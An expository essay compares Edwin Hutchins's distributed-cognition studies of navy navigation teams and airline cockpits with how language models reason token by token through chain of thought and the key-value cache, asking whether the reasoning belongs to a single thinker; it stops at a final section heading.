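# Distributed cognition in human teams as a model of step-by-step reasoning in language models

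## The question, and how a language model reasons one token at a time

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies thinking wherever it happens, including across several people and the instruments and written records they use. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it in the 1990s by closely observing people at work, especially ship navigation teams and airline crews. The approach is older than the language models behind today's chatbots, but the question of where thinking takes place applies to them too. Given a hard problem, a language model works through it at length in writing before it answers. It writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and each takes a separate run of computation.

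OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per problem, and advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens, counting the reply. Each token takes one run of the model. Suppose a correct answer appears after eight thousand runs. What did the reasoning? The last run produced the answer, but it relied on what came before. The model itself, meaning the fixed set of numbers that training produced, took part in every run and was not changed by any of them. The reasoner may be the whole sequence of runs, including the text, or reasoning may have taken place without a single reasoner.

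### One short sentence, step by step

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the sentence "Michael Jordan plays basketball" to explain how such a model works. If each word is one token and a user has typed "Michael Jordan plays", the model has to continue the sentence.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part then processes each token's list separately, combining its contents with what the model learned in training. In Beckmann and Butlin's simplified account, attention carries "Michael" over to the position of "Jordan", where the model combines the two names and retrieves the fact that this man plays basketball.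 Attention in a later layer carries that fact to "plays", the position from which the model predicts the next word. The model then uses the final list at that position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This whole run through the layers, from input to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

A forward pass produces a set of probabilities for the next token, and a sampling procedure draws one token from them. If "basketball" has a probability of 90 per cent and "golf" 2 per cent (the figures are invented), "Michael Jordan plays" will usually continue with "basketball" and occasionally with "golf". A token step is one forward pass plus the selection of one token. The text keeps only the chosen token, not the probabilities. If that token is "basketball", the next step starts from "Michael Jordan plays basketball" and very likely adds a full stop.

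Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the cycle as a formula:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here *Sₖ* is the text after *k* steps, *M* is one token step, and ⊕ means "join to the end". *M* is the same function at every step, and only the text grows.

If the model followed the formula literally, it would reprocess the entire text, including "Michael", for every new token. To avoid this repetition, working systems store two further lists of numbers that each attention part computes for every token. The key serves as an index to the information at that position, and the value holds the information. The stored keys and values are called the key-value cache, or simply the cache. After "basketball" is added to the text, only that token has to go through the layers. At each layer, the model forms a query for it, compares the query with the stored keys, and adds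 in the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

The text and the cache both connect one step with the next. Levy and colleagues hold that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens, while Beckmann and Butlin stress that the cache contains much more than the transcript alone. They can both be right, because recomputing the cache requires the model as well as the transcript.

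### Why the model writes its working down

The number of layers is fixed, so one forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation. Amii's *Chain of Thought Explained* (2026), a short introduction from a Canadian AI institute, compares 5 + 5 with 5 × (67 + 99) / 700 + 4/5. A model that has to answer immediately has the same number of operations for both. If it can write out intermediate steps, it can start with "67 + 99 = 166". Later steps can then read 166 from the text, multiply it by 5 to get 830, divide by 700 and add 4/5, which gives about 1.99. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes on the way to its answer, which its later steps can read.

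According to Amii, writing intermediate steps greatly improved performance on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The steps help partly because they add computation and partly because they let the model go back over its earlier work, which some problems require. For example, a model needed a chain of thought to determine reliably whether any route joined two cities in a road network. Levy and colleagues cite proofs that an accumulating text increases what this kind of model can compute, "at least for specific constructions".

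They still dislike the name "chain of thought" because it suggests that the text contains all of the reasoning, whereas a forward pass may do several calculations and add only one result to the text. The term is too well established to drop, but it labels a piece of text and doesn't show where the reasoning took place.

A second formula makes the step-by-step character of the thing plain. *Group Think* (2025), a paper on language models that reason together, gives the probability that a model writes a particular chain of thought *X*, with tokens numbered 1 to *K*, in response to an input *I*:

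$$p(X \mid I) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(x_k \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}, I)$$

The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the problem and everything written so far. The product has one factor for each token step and none for a separate overseer. The model could still plan inside its forward passes, but anything that keeps the reasoning coherent has to work through the steps themselves.

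Levy and colleagues compare this to working in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory resets to what it was when you first came in. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would soon learn to write down partial results, and perhaps to use abbreviations that only you understand. Eventually, the solution would be on the board.

In this picture, we assume that the same person is in the room throughout. But if a perfect duplicate came in from the corridor every ten seconds to replace that person, the board would fill up in the same way, and nobody could tell from the writing whether there had been one solver or eight thousand. Language models raise a similar difficulty, but with them it is also unclear whether there is a solver at all during a single interval.

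### What "distributed" means here

*Distributed cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) defines the approach and offers it as a foundation for research on how people use computers. Psychology has traditionally taken the individual person as its unit of analysis, the system whose representations and behaviour a study sets out to explain. Hollan and colleagues allow that this is sometimes exactly right, but in other cases the individual is too large a unit or too small. They set the limits of a cognitive process by the functional relations among its parts. The process includes whatever helps get the task done through its relations with the other elements, even if those elements are far apart or outside the skull. "A process is not cognitive simply because it happens in a brain", they write, and it does not stop being cognitive because it runs between several brains. They had found it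 productive to study a ship's bridge or an airline cockpit as one unit.

"Productive" is a suitably modest word for the claim. Choosing a unit of analysis is a decision about how to study something, and we judge that decision by what the study then explains. Treating the bridge of a ship as the unit does not yet show that the bridge has a mind.

The word "distributed" has two other meanings that don't apply here. One is the spreading of computation over many chips. A single conversation may well have one pass in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, an example Beckmann and Butlin take from the philosopher David Chalmers. The other concerns representations inside a neural network, where a feature such as "Michael" is a pattern across many numbers rather than the value of a single one.

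Hollan and colleagues describe three ways cognition can be distributed. Cognitive processes may spread across the members of a social group. They may involve coordination between internal structure, such as a person's memory, and external structure, such as a chart or a list. They may also spread through time, so that the products of earlier events change the nature of later ones.

Distribution through time applies directly to token steps. Once "166" is on the page, the next step is a different and easier problem. But very simple processes are distributed through time too. Levy and colleagues describe a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a series that turns up in counting problems, by working out each one from those before it. From 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, it obtains 42. The program's earlier results shape its later ones, but few people would call it a mind for that reason.

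Coordination between internal and external structure fits language models less well. The chain of thought resembles an external scratchpad, but people use scratchpads to supplement a memory they already have. Levy and colleagues argue that for a language model, only the tokens carry over from one cycle to the next, which would make them the only memory the process has. The cache is even harder to classify because it consists of the model's internal states, kept after the pass that computed them. Whether the text and the cache count as internal or external depends on where one draws the model's boundary.

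The idea of distribution across a group applies literally to some systems made up of several agents. *Group Think* describes arrangements in which agents take turns, and each writes a complete chain of thought after receiving the problem and the chains that the others have already produced. Those agents can be treated as members of a group, but the token steps of a single model are poor candidates. A sailor who takes bearings remains on the team from one bearing to the next, knows some things the others do not, and may later learn a different post. A token step is an event that happens once and uses the same trained model as every other step.

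Hollan and colleagues still give a reason to try the comparison with teams. They argue that thinking involves transmitting and transforming information, and that stable patterns in how information moves reflect an underlying cognitive architecture. Social organization largely determines how information moves through a group, so they consider it a kind of cognitive architecture. They call it an "odd consequence" that the concepts used to describe groups can also describe what happens within one mind. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had already used them this way in *Society of Mind* (1986), which describes a brain as a society of specialized agencies. The same concepts may also describe a chain of thought, but because they fit both teams and single brains, we can't use them alone to decide which of the two a language model is more like.

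### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The reasoning is distributed" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

1. The process is distributed: the work that leads to the answer runs over several parts or steps, each of which depends on what others have produced.
2. The whole is a cognitive system: the parts, taken together, handle representations in a way that explains how a cognitive task gets done.
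3. The whole is one thinker: there is a single subject to which the reasoning belongs. (Some of the literature calls such a subject a "cognizer".)

Three friends work out a restaurant bill. Anna reads the items aloud, Ben writes them in columns and adds them up, and Carla works out the tip on her phone. The process is distributed in all of Hollan and colleagues' senses: across people, between heads and paper, and through time, because Carla needs Ben's total. The table is also arguably a small cognitive system. To explain why the total came out right, or four euros short, we have to follow the figures from the receipt to Anna's voice to Ben's columns, because an account of Ben's head alone would miss an item that Anna misread. Yet nobody supposes that the three friends and the paper together form another thinker who did the sum.

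Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, defends this common-sense verdict as a general thesis. He argues that when we say a group solved a problem, we are committed to there being several agents of the outcome, but not to the group being a further agent, even if no member could have managed the task alone. He rejects arguments from group problem solving to a group-level mind as invalid or question-begging.

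His point also applies to language models. If eight thousand steps achieve what one step could not, it doesn't follow that together they make up a thinker. The rest of the restaurant case is harder to apply. Anna, Ben and Carla are already thinkers, so the reasoning belongs to them even if the table as a whole is not a thinker. Nobody has shown that a single forward pass is a thinker. Anyone who denies that the whole chain is a thinker must then either show that some smaller part of the process is one or accept that the reasoning belongs to no one.

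Philosophers who agree that a conversation runs over many separate forward passes disagree about how strongly those passes are linked and what kind of entity, if any, such links would support. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation, which he considers a better candidate than the abstract model or the hardware. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jonathan Birch finds too little psychological connection between successive passes for any lasting entity to span them, and calls the character that seems to persist an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks what attention carries forward from token to token.

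## Choosing what to study: a navigation team instead of a navigator

In November 1980, Hutchins was aboard a US Navy ship to find out what the operators of its steam plant knew, and he had spent most of a week below the waterline with the boilers. For the last few hours, as the ship came down Puget Sound to Seattle, he went up to the navigation bridge, partly for the fresh air. He justified the visit as a chance to see where the engine orders came from, and he logged 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes. But the work of the navigation team caught his attention more, as Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Cognition in the Wild*.

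The project began in earnest in the summer of 1984. Hutchins was then a civilian psychologist at a Navy research centre in San Diego, free to study whatever he liked, and he had navigated racing yachts. He wanted to look at how individuals think during real work rather than in a laboratory. He realized only after his first study period at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread across a group. His own field, cognitive anthropology, had asked what a person has to know and looked for the answer inside that person. Hutchins instead treated the whole navigation team as a single computational system.

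In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins report that they watched navigators on several ships during real operations rather than simulations, and took notes every time. They made extensive audio recordings aboard two ships, and both audio and video recordings aboard another. The conversations in Hutchins's book come directly from audio recordings, though he changed the names of the people and of the ship, a helicopter carrier he calls the *Palau*. *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation* describes how he later digitized his videos and reviewed them to see how the team adapts to disturbances.

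This is a detailed record of a narrow subject. In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a mostly hostile review of the book, Shalizi considers the field data by far its most valuable part. He points out that the data cover one task on a couple of ships, in an organization that people with ordinary views about teamwork have been redesigning for centuries. Such a crew may well divide its work more neatly than most groups.

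### The fix cycle

Close to land, the crew has to find the ship's position every few minutes, which it does by taking bearings of landmarks. A bearing is the direction from the ship to a landmark, in degrees clockwise from north. If a lighthouse bears 090, it lies due east, so the ship must be somewhere on the line that runs due west from the lighthouse. The crew draws this line on a chart and calls it a line of position. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is at the point where the two cross, which is called a fix.

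Two lines are enough in principle to fix a position, but navigators usually draw three. Because no measurement is perfect, the three lines rarely meet at a point and instead form a small triangle. A large triangle is a sign to the crew that something went wrong at some step. Hutchins remarks in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that a navigator's anxiety generally grows with the size of the triangle.

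According to Charles Bazerman's review of the book in *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), up to ten people take part in the routine aboard the *Palau*, and they usually repeat it every three minutes.

Before anyone looks at a landmark, the quartermaster of the watch, who is the senior person at the chart, chooses three landmarks for the next fix. The lines from them have to cross at steep angles, because two nearly parallel lines leave the position vague. The ship will have moved by the next fix, so the choice depends on its predicted position, which the crew finds by extending the ship's course from the last fix at its planned speed.

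Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the ship. At a signal over the intercom, they sight the landmarks through a telescopic device with a scale of degrees. The scale takes its directions from the gyrocompass, which uses a spinning rotor to find true north. A bearing taker needs to recognize the landmark, read the scale at the right moment and report the number without talking over anyone else, but he doesn't need to know where the ship is. Seifert and Hutchins observe that for him a bearing may be no more than three digits.

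The recorder, on the bridge, hears each bearing over the intercom, writes it in a log and repeats it aloud, which turns it from speech into writing and back into speech. He doesn't need to see the landmark or draw on the chart, but he does have to keep each bearing with the right landmark.

The plotter turns the digits back into a direction. He sets the number on the hoey, a protractor with a long arm. He then lays the hoey on the chart so that the arm passes through the printed landmark and the base lines up with the chart's north, and pencils a short line near the ship's expected position. To do this, he needs to know how the chart represents the harbour and roughly where the ship should be. Three of these lines give the ship's position.

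Meanwhile, another sailor measures and records the depth of the water. The navigator and an assistant supervise, compare the fix with other evidence such as radar, and give orders to the helmsman. The crew then repeats the cycle. At one fix every three minutes, it needs sixty bearings an hour.

Each new instrument reading replaces the last, but the result stays on the chart. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a short case description based on Hutchins's book, makes this distinction and adds that the marks on the chart don't record who did what. The pencilled line is equally useful for the next prediction whoever took the bearing.

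The timing of the cycle also makes the ship's speed easier to calculate. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 paper by Hutchins, mentions the "three minute rule" for doing this. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, and an hour contains twenty intervals of three minutes. A ship that covers 1,200 yards in the three minutes between two fixes would cover 24,000 yards, or 12 nautical miles, in an hour, so its speed is 12 knots. The navigator only has to divide the distance in yards by 100. Hutchins argued in the paper that such methods replace a hard task with an easy one rather than making anyone better at arithmetic.

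### Why no member performs the whole computation

The team computes the ship's position from three landmarks on the shore. The bearing takers read the bearing of each landmark, the recorder passes the bearings to the plotter, and the plotter draws them as lines on the chart to find the position. The plotter comes closest to doing the whole computation, but he works from numbers that someone else has read. If we studied only what was in his head, we could explain how he turned a bearing of 126 into a pencilled line, but not why the bearing was 126.

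Bazerman says that no one on the bridge is aware of everything going on at any moment. The navigator has an overview from long experience, but he too works mainly from the charts and logs in front of him.

A member may still be able to do the whole task. Sailors begin with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and move on to recording and plotting. According to Seifert and Hutchins, this is the same path the information takes, so senior sailors have already done the jobs that supply their information. Away from restricted waters, one person often does the whole task alone. Near a harbour, the work may be more than one person can do in the time available. The crew divides it because nobody can stand on both sides of the ship and at the chart within the same few seconds.

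Hutchins describes all this as computation, meaning that a representation changes form as it passes through a series of media, which here include the scale, the spoken number, the log and the chart. He makes no particular claim about what kind of computation goes on inside a sailor's head, except that it is part of the larger process. This approach is practical because much of what passes between people and tools can be heard or seen, so a researcher with a tape recorder can follow it. He also warns that the people in this system are not just computing elements. Military rank, for instance, affects who talks to whom and how, and therefore where information goes.

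Hutchins separates the task from the means of doing it, which lets him compare the Navy crew with traditional navigators in Micronesia, who cross open ocean without charts and judge their progress by how islands beside their route line up with the rising and setting points of stars. He argues that one abstract description of the problem covers both traditions, which differ in their representations and in how those are physically implemented. If he is right, finding a position at sea doesn't require a recorder or a pencilled triangle. Those belong to one system for doing it, and to explain how that system works we have to study its parts together.

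### The gyrocompass failure

The whole fix cycle depends on the gyrocompass. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) analyses what happened when a breakdown in the engineering plant disabled the gyrocompass while a large ship was entering harbour. The crew had to keep navigating without it.

A bearing taker without a gyrocompass can still measure a landmark's relative bearing, which is its angle clockwise from the ship's bow. To draw a line on the chart, however, the plotter needs the direction from true north. The crew therefore has to know which way the ship is pointing, and must now rely on a magnetic compass. That compass needs two corrections. The ship's own iron disturbs it, by an amount known as deviation, which changes with the ship's heading. Magnetic north also differs from true north, by an amount known as variation, which depends on where the ship is. The ordinary rule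 for combining these figures is:

$$\text{true bearing} = \text{compass heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation} + \text{relative bearing}$$

Corrections to the east count as positive and corrections to the west as negative. Suppose the compass shows a heading of 350 degrees, the deviation is 2 degrees east, the variation is 14 degrees east, and a pier lies 120 degrees clockwise from the bow. The sum is 350 + 2 + 14 + 120 = 486 degrees. A full circle has 360 degrees, so the pier's true bearing is 486 − 360 = 126 degrees.

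Before the breakdown, the plotter could set the reported number straight on the hoey. Now he needs three additions for each line, or nine for a fix. But the first three terms describe the ship and its surroundings, and they are the same for every landmark as long as the ship does not turn between sightings. If somebody adds them up once, 350 + 2 + 14 = 366, each landmark needs only one more addition. With two invented landmarks beside the pier, the work looks like this:

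| Landmark | Relative bearing | Each line worked out separately | Using the shared sum | True bearing |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Tower | 45 | 350 + 2 + 14 + 45 = 411 | 366 + 45 = 411 | 51 |
| Pier | 120 | 350 + 2 + 14 + 120 = 486 | 366 + 120 = 486 | 126 |
| Lighthouse | 340 | 350 + 2 + 14 + 340 = 706 | 366 + 340 = 706 | 346 |
| Additions needed | | 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 | |

The order of the terms affects the amount of work but not the answer. Someone who starts with the pier's relative bearing gets 120 + 350 = 470, then 472, then 486, and none of the intermediate results helps with the lighthouse. To get a number we can reuse for other bearings, we have to add the heading and its two corrections first. We can reuse it only until the ship turns, because the compass heading and the deviation both change then.

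The order of the sum is also tied to how the team is organized. Someone has to read the magnetic compass, someone has to look up the corrections, and whoever adds the relative bearing must already have the 366 when that bearing arrives. The old routine had no such job. The crew had to find a workable procedure and decide who would do each part, while the ship kept moving.

Hutchins describes a "rather chaotic search" through both kinds of alternative, after which the team reached a stable way of working. He says that in retrospect it looked like just the sort of arrangement one would hope a designer could produce. Some parts of the response came from conscious reflection, but nobody designed the way the team divided the thinking. That arose as individuals adapted to what they saw as local demands. Hutchins concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any of the participants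 did. They may have come to represent it, and so to learn it, once it was in place.

Suppose, for example, that the recorder has written down 366 while working out the first bearing. When the second relative bearing comes in, the 366 is still in front of him, and he adds the new bearing to it because that is quicker than starting again. The plotter notices that the bearings he receives are already corrected, so he stops correcting them himself. At the next fix, both do the same again. One person now calculates and the other plots, although neither has thought about how the team should be organized.

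"Discovered" is a strong word for this. Walkers who each take the shortest way across a lawn will wear a path into it, and we can explain the path without supposing that the group knew where it should go. But the episode does count against the common-sense view Hutchins set out to test, that somebody plans a reorganization and the group then carries it out. To explain the crew's division of labour, we have to look at how each person's changes altered the work that reached the others, not just at what each sailor knew beforehand. This is only one incident, though, and another crew might have settled on a worse arrangement or waited for an officer to assign the jobs.

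### Does the choice assume what it is meant to show?

Hutchins says in his introduction that he hopes to show that human thinking is itself cultural and social, not just influenced by culture and society. He plans to do this by drawing the boundary of his unit of analysis outside the individual's skin. Stated this way, the argument looks circular. If we decide at the start that the team is the cognitive unit, then the charts and the intercom will count as parts of a cognitive process.

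Shalizi objects that the evidence does not undermine traditional cognitive science, which studies individuals who solve problems by manipulating symbols. As far as he can see, the bridge may be just a special environment for several such people, with tools and colleagues that make each person's task easier. He wants to see a representation that belongs to the system and can't be assigned to any single person, and he finds none. He says the chart is an external representation for the quartermaster, not an internal one for the ship.

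Button (1997), in *Book Review*, objects to Hutchins's vocabulary and asks what we gain by calling a division of labour a computational architecture. He admires Hutchins's account of the work, but thinks it would describe what the navigators do just as convincingly without any of the cognitive science. Sociologists already had several ways of explaining how people coordinate their actions.

Hutchins later replied to the charge of circularity by claiming less. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) says that distributed cognition is a way of looking at any case of cognition and makes no empirical claims of its own, so no experiment could prove or disprove it. The boundary of the unit depends on the scale one chooses to study and may move during an activity. Someone who adopts this perspective can still ask empirical questions, such as whether a system has a centre,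 or where so little information flows that it makes sense to draw a boundary.

This reply answers the objection, because a choice of what to study isn't a premise and so can't assume the conclusion. But choosing to study the crew instead of the quartermaster then has to be justified by what it explains.

On that test, Button seems to me only half right. We can describe who spoke and who drew the line without mentioning computation, but to explain why one way of arranging the work takes five additions and another takes nine, we have to treat it as a computation and follow the numbers through it. Shalizi could make the better reply that a navigator working alone with a pencil would save the same four additions, so the saving does not show that we need to study the team. We do need the larger unit to explain how the 366 reached the right person at the right moment when nobody had planned for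 it. Even then, Shalizi could accept the explanation and still regard the crew as individual problem-solvers responding to one another. Hutchins has also conceded part of the complaint that he lacks a theory of how people think together. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he calls his book's answer to how cognitive properties arise from people's interaction with their surroundings "profoundly incomplete".

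Anyone studying a language model has to make the same choice. One forward pass may be enough to explain how a model links "Michael Jordan" to basketball. But to explain why a long calculation ended in 1.99, if the model worked out 166 many tokens earlier and wrote it down, we also need to study the earlier steps and the text and cache that connect them.

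## Following information from one medium to the next: an airliner's landing speeds

After choosing a unit of analysis, we have to trace how information moves through it. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) does this for an airliner preparing to land. Hutchins asks the same questions about the cockpit that psychologists ask about a person, namely how it represents information and how those representations change as they pass from one medium, such as a printed card, to another, such as a pilot's memory.

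By then Hutchins had spent six years on aviation safety research and had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit. He also held a commercial pilot's certificate. In the paper, he gives a "somewhat stylized account" of the procedure in one airline's manual for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, rather than describing any one of those flights. He writes that he did not know how to present real observations to non-pilots without overwhelming them with technical detail.

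The paper is therefore useful for understanding how the procedure works when a crew follows it, but not for estimating how often it goes wrong. Hutchins never saw a crew fail to work out and set the landing speeds on any of his flights. He says that crews do sometimes miss such items, and that the result can be a fatal accident.

### From a weight to the shape of a wing

An airliner's wings are designed for fast flight. If the aircraft slows too much, the wings stall, meaning they abruptly lose lift, and the aircraft loses height. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends panels called slats from the front of the wing and flaps from the back. Each slat and flap setting has its own minimum safe speed, which also depends on the aircraft's weight.

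The crew can't extend all the panels early, because fast air puts heavy loads on them. Pilots following the manual wait until the aircraft is near the minimum speed for its current setting. So they have to match the wing's setting to the speed fairly precisely, several times, during a busy part of the flight.

One pilot flies the aircraft while the other talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists and operates its systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still time to spare, the second pilot reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel display, which is 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's example. The pilot then opens a booklet, which has a card for roughly every 2,000 pounds, to the card for 122,000.

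The card lists eight speeds. The minimum speed is 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed is 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot can read them without doing any arithmetic because each card gives the speeds for one weight.

The second pilot props the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot has a round airspeed dial with small black markers on its rim, called speed bugs. Both pilots slide their markers by hand to 227, 177, 152 and 128. The flying pilot repeats the numbers so the other can check them.

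Ten to fifteen minutes later, the aircraft begins to slow. As the needle approaches the marker at 227, the flying pilot calls for "Flaps 0", the setting that extends only the slats. The second pilot moves a handle to the matching label, and the slats come out. The crew continues in the same way as the needle approaches the later markers.

By this stage, the pilots no longer need the number 227. They have used a weight to find a page, read numbers from the page, and marked them as positions on a dial. When the needle comes near one of those positions, one pilot gives a spoken command and the other responds by changing the shape of the wing.

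### What each medium can do

The same speeds exist in several media at once, and those media have quite different properties.

| Medium | How long it lasts | Who can read it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed card | The print lasts for the life of the aircraft; the choice of page lasts for the flight | Both pilots, once the card is on display | A pilot opens the wrong page, misreads a number or mislays the booklet |
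| Speech | Only while someone is speaking | Anyone listening at that moment | The listener misses or mishears it |
| Markers on the dial | Until someone moves them | The pilot at that dial, and the other by looking across | A pilot sets a marker in the wrong place |
| A pilot's memory | Unknown | Only that pilot, who can tell the other | Another task interferes, or the pilot swaps two digits |

A lasting record is useful only for information that stays true. The relation between weight and safe speed holds for as long as the aircraft flies, so it can be printed. The speeds for a particular landing apply only to that approach, so the pilots set them with sliding markers that they can move for the next one. Speech leaves no record, but a pilot can hear it while looking at something else.

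Errors are also easier to detect in some media than in others. If a pilot swaps two digits while setting one marker, that marker will disagree with the card and with the other pilot's dial. If the pilot opens the booklet at the wrong weight, all eight speeds on the card are wrong, and if both pilots copy them correctly, their dials will still agree with each other and with the card. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the weight on the card with the weight on the fuel display, which is a few inches above the card's usual place.

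Computers have since taken over much of this work, but people still type data into them. SKYbrary's *FMS Data Input Errors*, a page in an aviation safety reference, describes an industry study that found 309 safety reports of mistyped flight-computer data between 2007 and 2011. A fifth involved aircraft performance data, and the rest involved navigation. The study counted reports, so it doesn't measure how often pilots make such mistakes.

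### Why Hutchins says the markers don't help pilots remember

Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the markers a memory aid, and his reason is the central argument of the paper. Without them, a pilot would have to remember that 227 is the first important speed, read the current speed from the dial, and compare the two numbers. With a marker at 227, he only has to see whether the needle is getting close to it.

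Like the navigators' three-minute rule, the markers make the pilot's task easier without improving his mental abilities. He judges where two things are on a dial, though he still has to remember which wing setting goes with which marker. Hutchins describes experienced pilots as seeing the dial in regions: slats only between 227 and 177, the smaller flap settings between 177 and 152, the larger ones between 152 and 128, and danger below that. The markers show only the boundaries of these regions, so the pilots have to supply the labels themselves.

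Hutchins concludes that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, partly through the markers. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, apply a similar idea to the software that engineers build around language models. They take it from the psychologist Donald Norman, whose example is a shopping list, which lets the shopper recognize the items instead of having to recall them. Similarly, a model working on a large program can look up the project's conventions in a stored file, which makes its problem easier even if the model itself is unchanged.

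Hutchins overstates his point slightly when he writes that adding the markers "does nothing to alter the memory of the pilots". Elsewhere in the paper, he says that hearing the speeds and setting them on the dial may help a pilot retain them, so the markers could well improve memory a little. He needs only the weaker claim that the approach doesn't depend on this improvement. A pilot who has forgotten the number 227 can still call for the slats at the right moment, as long as the marker is in the right place.

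We could test this in a simulator by covering the markers halfway through the descent and asking the pilots for the speeds. Hutchins reports no such experiment, and he admits he can't say how long the pilots' own memories last or how good they are. He bases his argument on an analysis of what the task requires.

### The orange marker

The dial has one more marker, which is orange and which pilots call the salmon bug. It shows the target speed for the aircraft's automatic systems. On the final approach both pilots use it too, and the second pilot has to speak up whenever the speed is more than five knots from the target.

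The second pilot can check the five-knot limit by looking at whether the needle points to any part of the orange marker. The marker's base is about ten knots wide on this part of the dial, so with the target at 128 it covers the scale from about 123 to 133. The needle points to the marker at 131 but not at 135. Someone who read only the written procedure would assume that the pilot subtracts instead, working out 135 − 128 = 7 and calling out that they are seven knots fast.

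Pilots, not the marker's designers, discovered this use for it. An engineer who wrote the specification for the airspeed dial on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification did not state the width of the marker's base. The draughtsmen drew the marker to fit between the large ticks on the scale, which are ten knots apart, so that it would be easy to find and would never hide more than one tick.

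A pilot flying alone could use the trick just as well, but a second pilot moves the information into another medium, speech. When he sees that the needle is off the marker, he says something like "five knots fast". The flying pilot hears this and can keep watching the runway and the angle of descent.

In later cockpits, speed tapes replaced many of the round dials. A speed tape is a vertical strip on a screen that shows the current speed as a number on a moving scale. In a 1999 report for NASA, *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins looks at what pilots lost with the change. The tape is accurate and easy to read, but it looks much the same at any speed, so the pilot has to look straight at it, read a number and then think about what the number means. A round dial keeps the whole range of possible speeds in view, and it looks different when the aircraft is fast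 and when it is slow, which a pilot can notice from the corner of an eye.

If pilots used an airspeed instrument only to read the airspeed, the change should have made no difference. Hutchins reports that many pilots disliked the tapes but couldn't explain why, and that investigators had linked at least one fatal accident to a loss of speed awareness with a digital tape. This fits his theory, though complaints and a single accident are thin evidence. Comparing how well the same pilots hold their speed with each instrument would have been a much better test.

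### A procedure for tracing other systems

Hutchins doesn't present his method as a recipe, but the cockpit paper follows an order that we can reuse:

1. List every medium that carries the information, including any we can't see directly.
2. Follow each transformation, from the first medium to the final action.
3. Note what each component has to do for its transformation to work.
4. Compare what the whole system can do with what each part could do by itself.

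The first step is easy to get wrong. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argue that Hutchins's description of the cockpit is incomplete because much of flying consists of flows of practised bodily movements. They studied pilots in simulator assessments, and had them think aloud and later comment on recordings of their performance. The flows became visible when pilots flew more than one kind of aircraft, because they would start a sequence learned in one cockpit in another where it didn't belong. Pilots' practised movements may therefore carry information that isn't on any card or dial. Hutchins lists the pilots' memories, but he discusses them mainly as memories for numbers and the meanings of markers.

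Hutchins first gives the procedure as a pilot would explain it, then traces the representations outside the pilots, and then asks what must go on inside their heads. The order of the second and third steps matters because the outside trace limits the possible answers about what happens inside. For example, by looking at the orange marker, he could see that the pilot glances at it instead of doing a subtraction. If he had begun with the pilot's mind, he might have tried to explain a calculation that the pilot never makes.

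The fourth step is clearest in another example from Hutchins's NASA report. Air traffic control often tells a crew to be at a certain altitude by a certain point on the route. Suppose the point is 60 nautical miles away, the aircraft is flying at 360 nautical miles an hour, and it has to descend 12,000 feet. In an older aircraft, the pilot works out that getting there will take ten minutes, divides 12,000 by 10, and descends at 1,200 feet a minute.

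On the Boeing displays that Hutchins describes, a pilot instructed to cross a point at a required altitude enters that altitude, and a green arc appears on the map where the aircraft will reach it at its present speed and rate of descent. The pilot adjusts the descent until the arc lies between the aircraft and the point. The pilot hasn't calculated a rate, and the computer has no record that the altitude goes with that point, so neither solves the whole problem alone. To explain the solution, we need the arc, the aircraft's response to the controls, and the pilot's knowledge of the instruction.

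### What it means for a cockpit to remember

In the landing-speed example, the fourth step produces a memory that belongs to the larger system. Hutchins calls the process memory because the crew creates a representation, the cockpit stores it, and the crew later uses it to organize their actions. The pilots' own memories are involved, but he argues that even a complete theory of individual memory would not explain how this process works, though it would explain why the cockpit needs so many devices outside the pilots' heads.

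His definition is broad. Someone who sets an alarm clock at night also creates a representation that the clock keeps and that affects what happens in the morning. The cockpit has far more parts, and its crew can check one representation against another, but under this definition the difference is one of degree. Philosophers dispute whether meeting the definition is enough to make the cockpit a cognitive system.

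Hutchins's argument concerns where the speeds are, how they get there and what the crew does with them. He does not claim that the cockpit is aware of anything, and his argument would be the same if only the people on board were aware. When he writes that a marker is less likely than a pilot's memory to "forget" its value, he puts the verb in quotation marks.

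## Tracing a language model's reasoning in the same way

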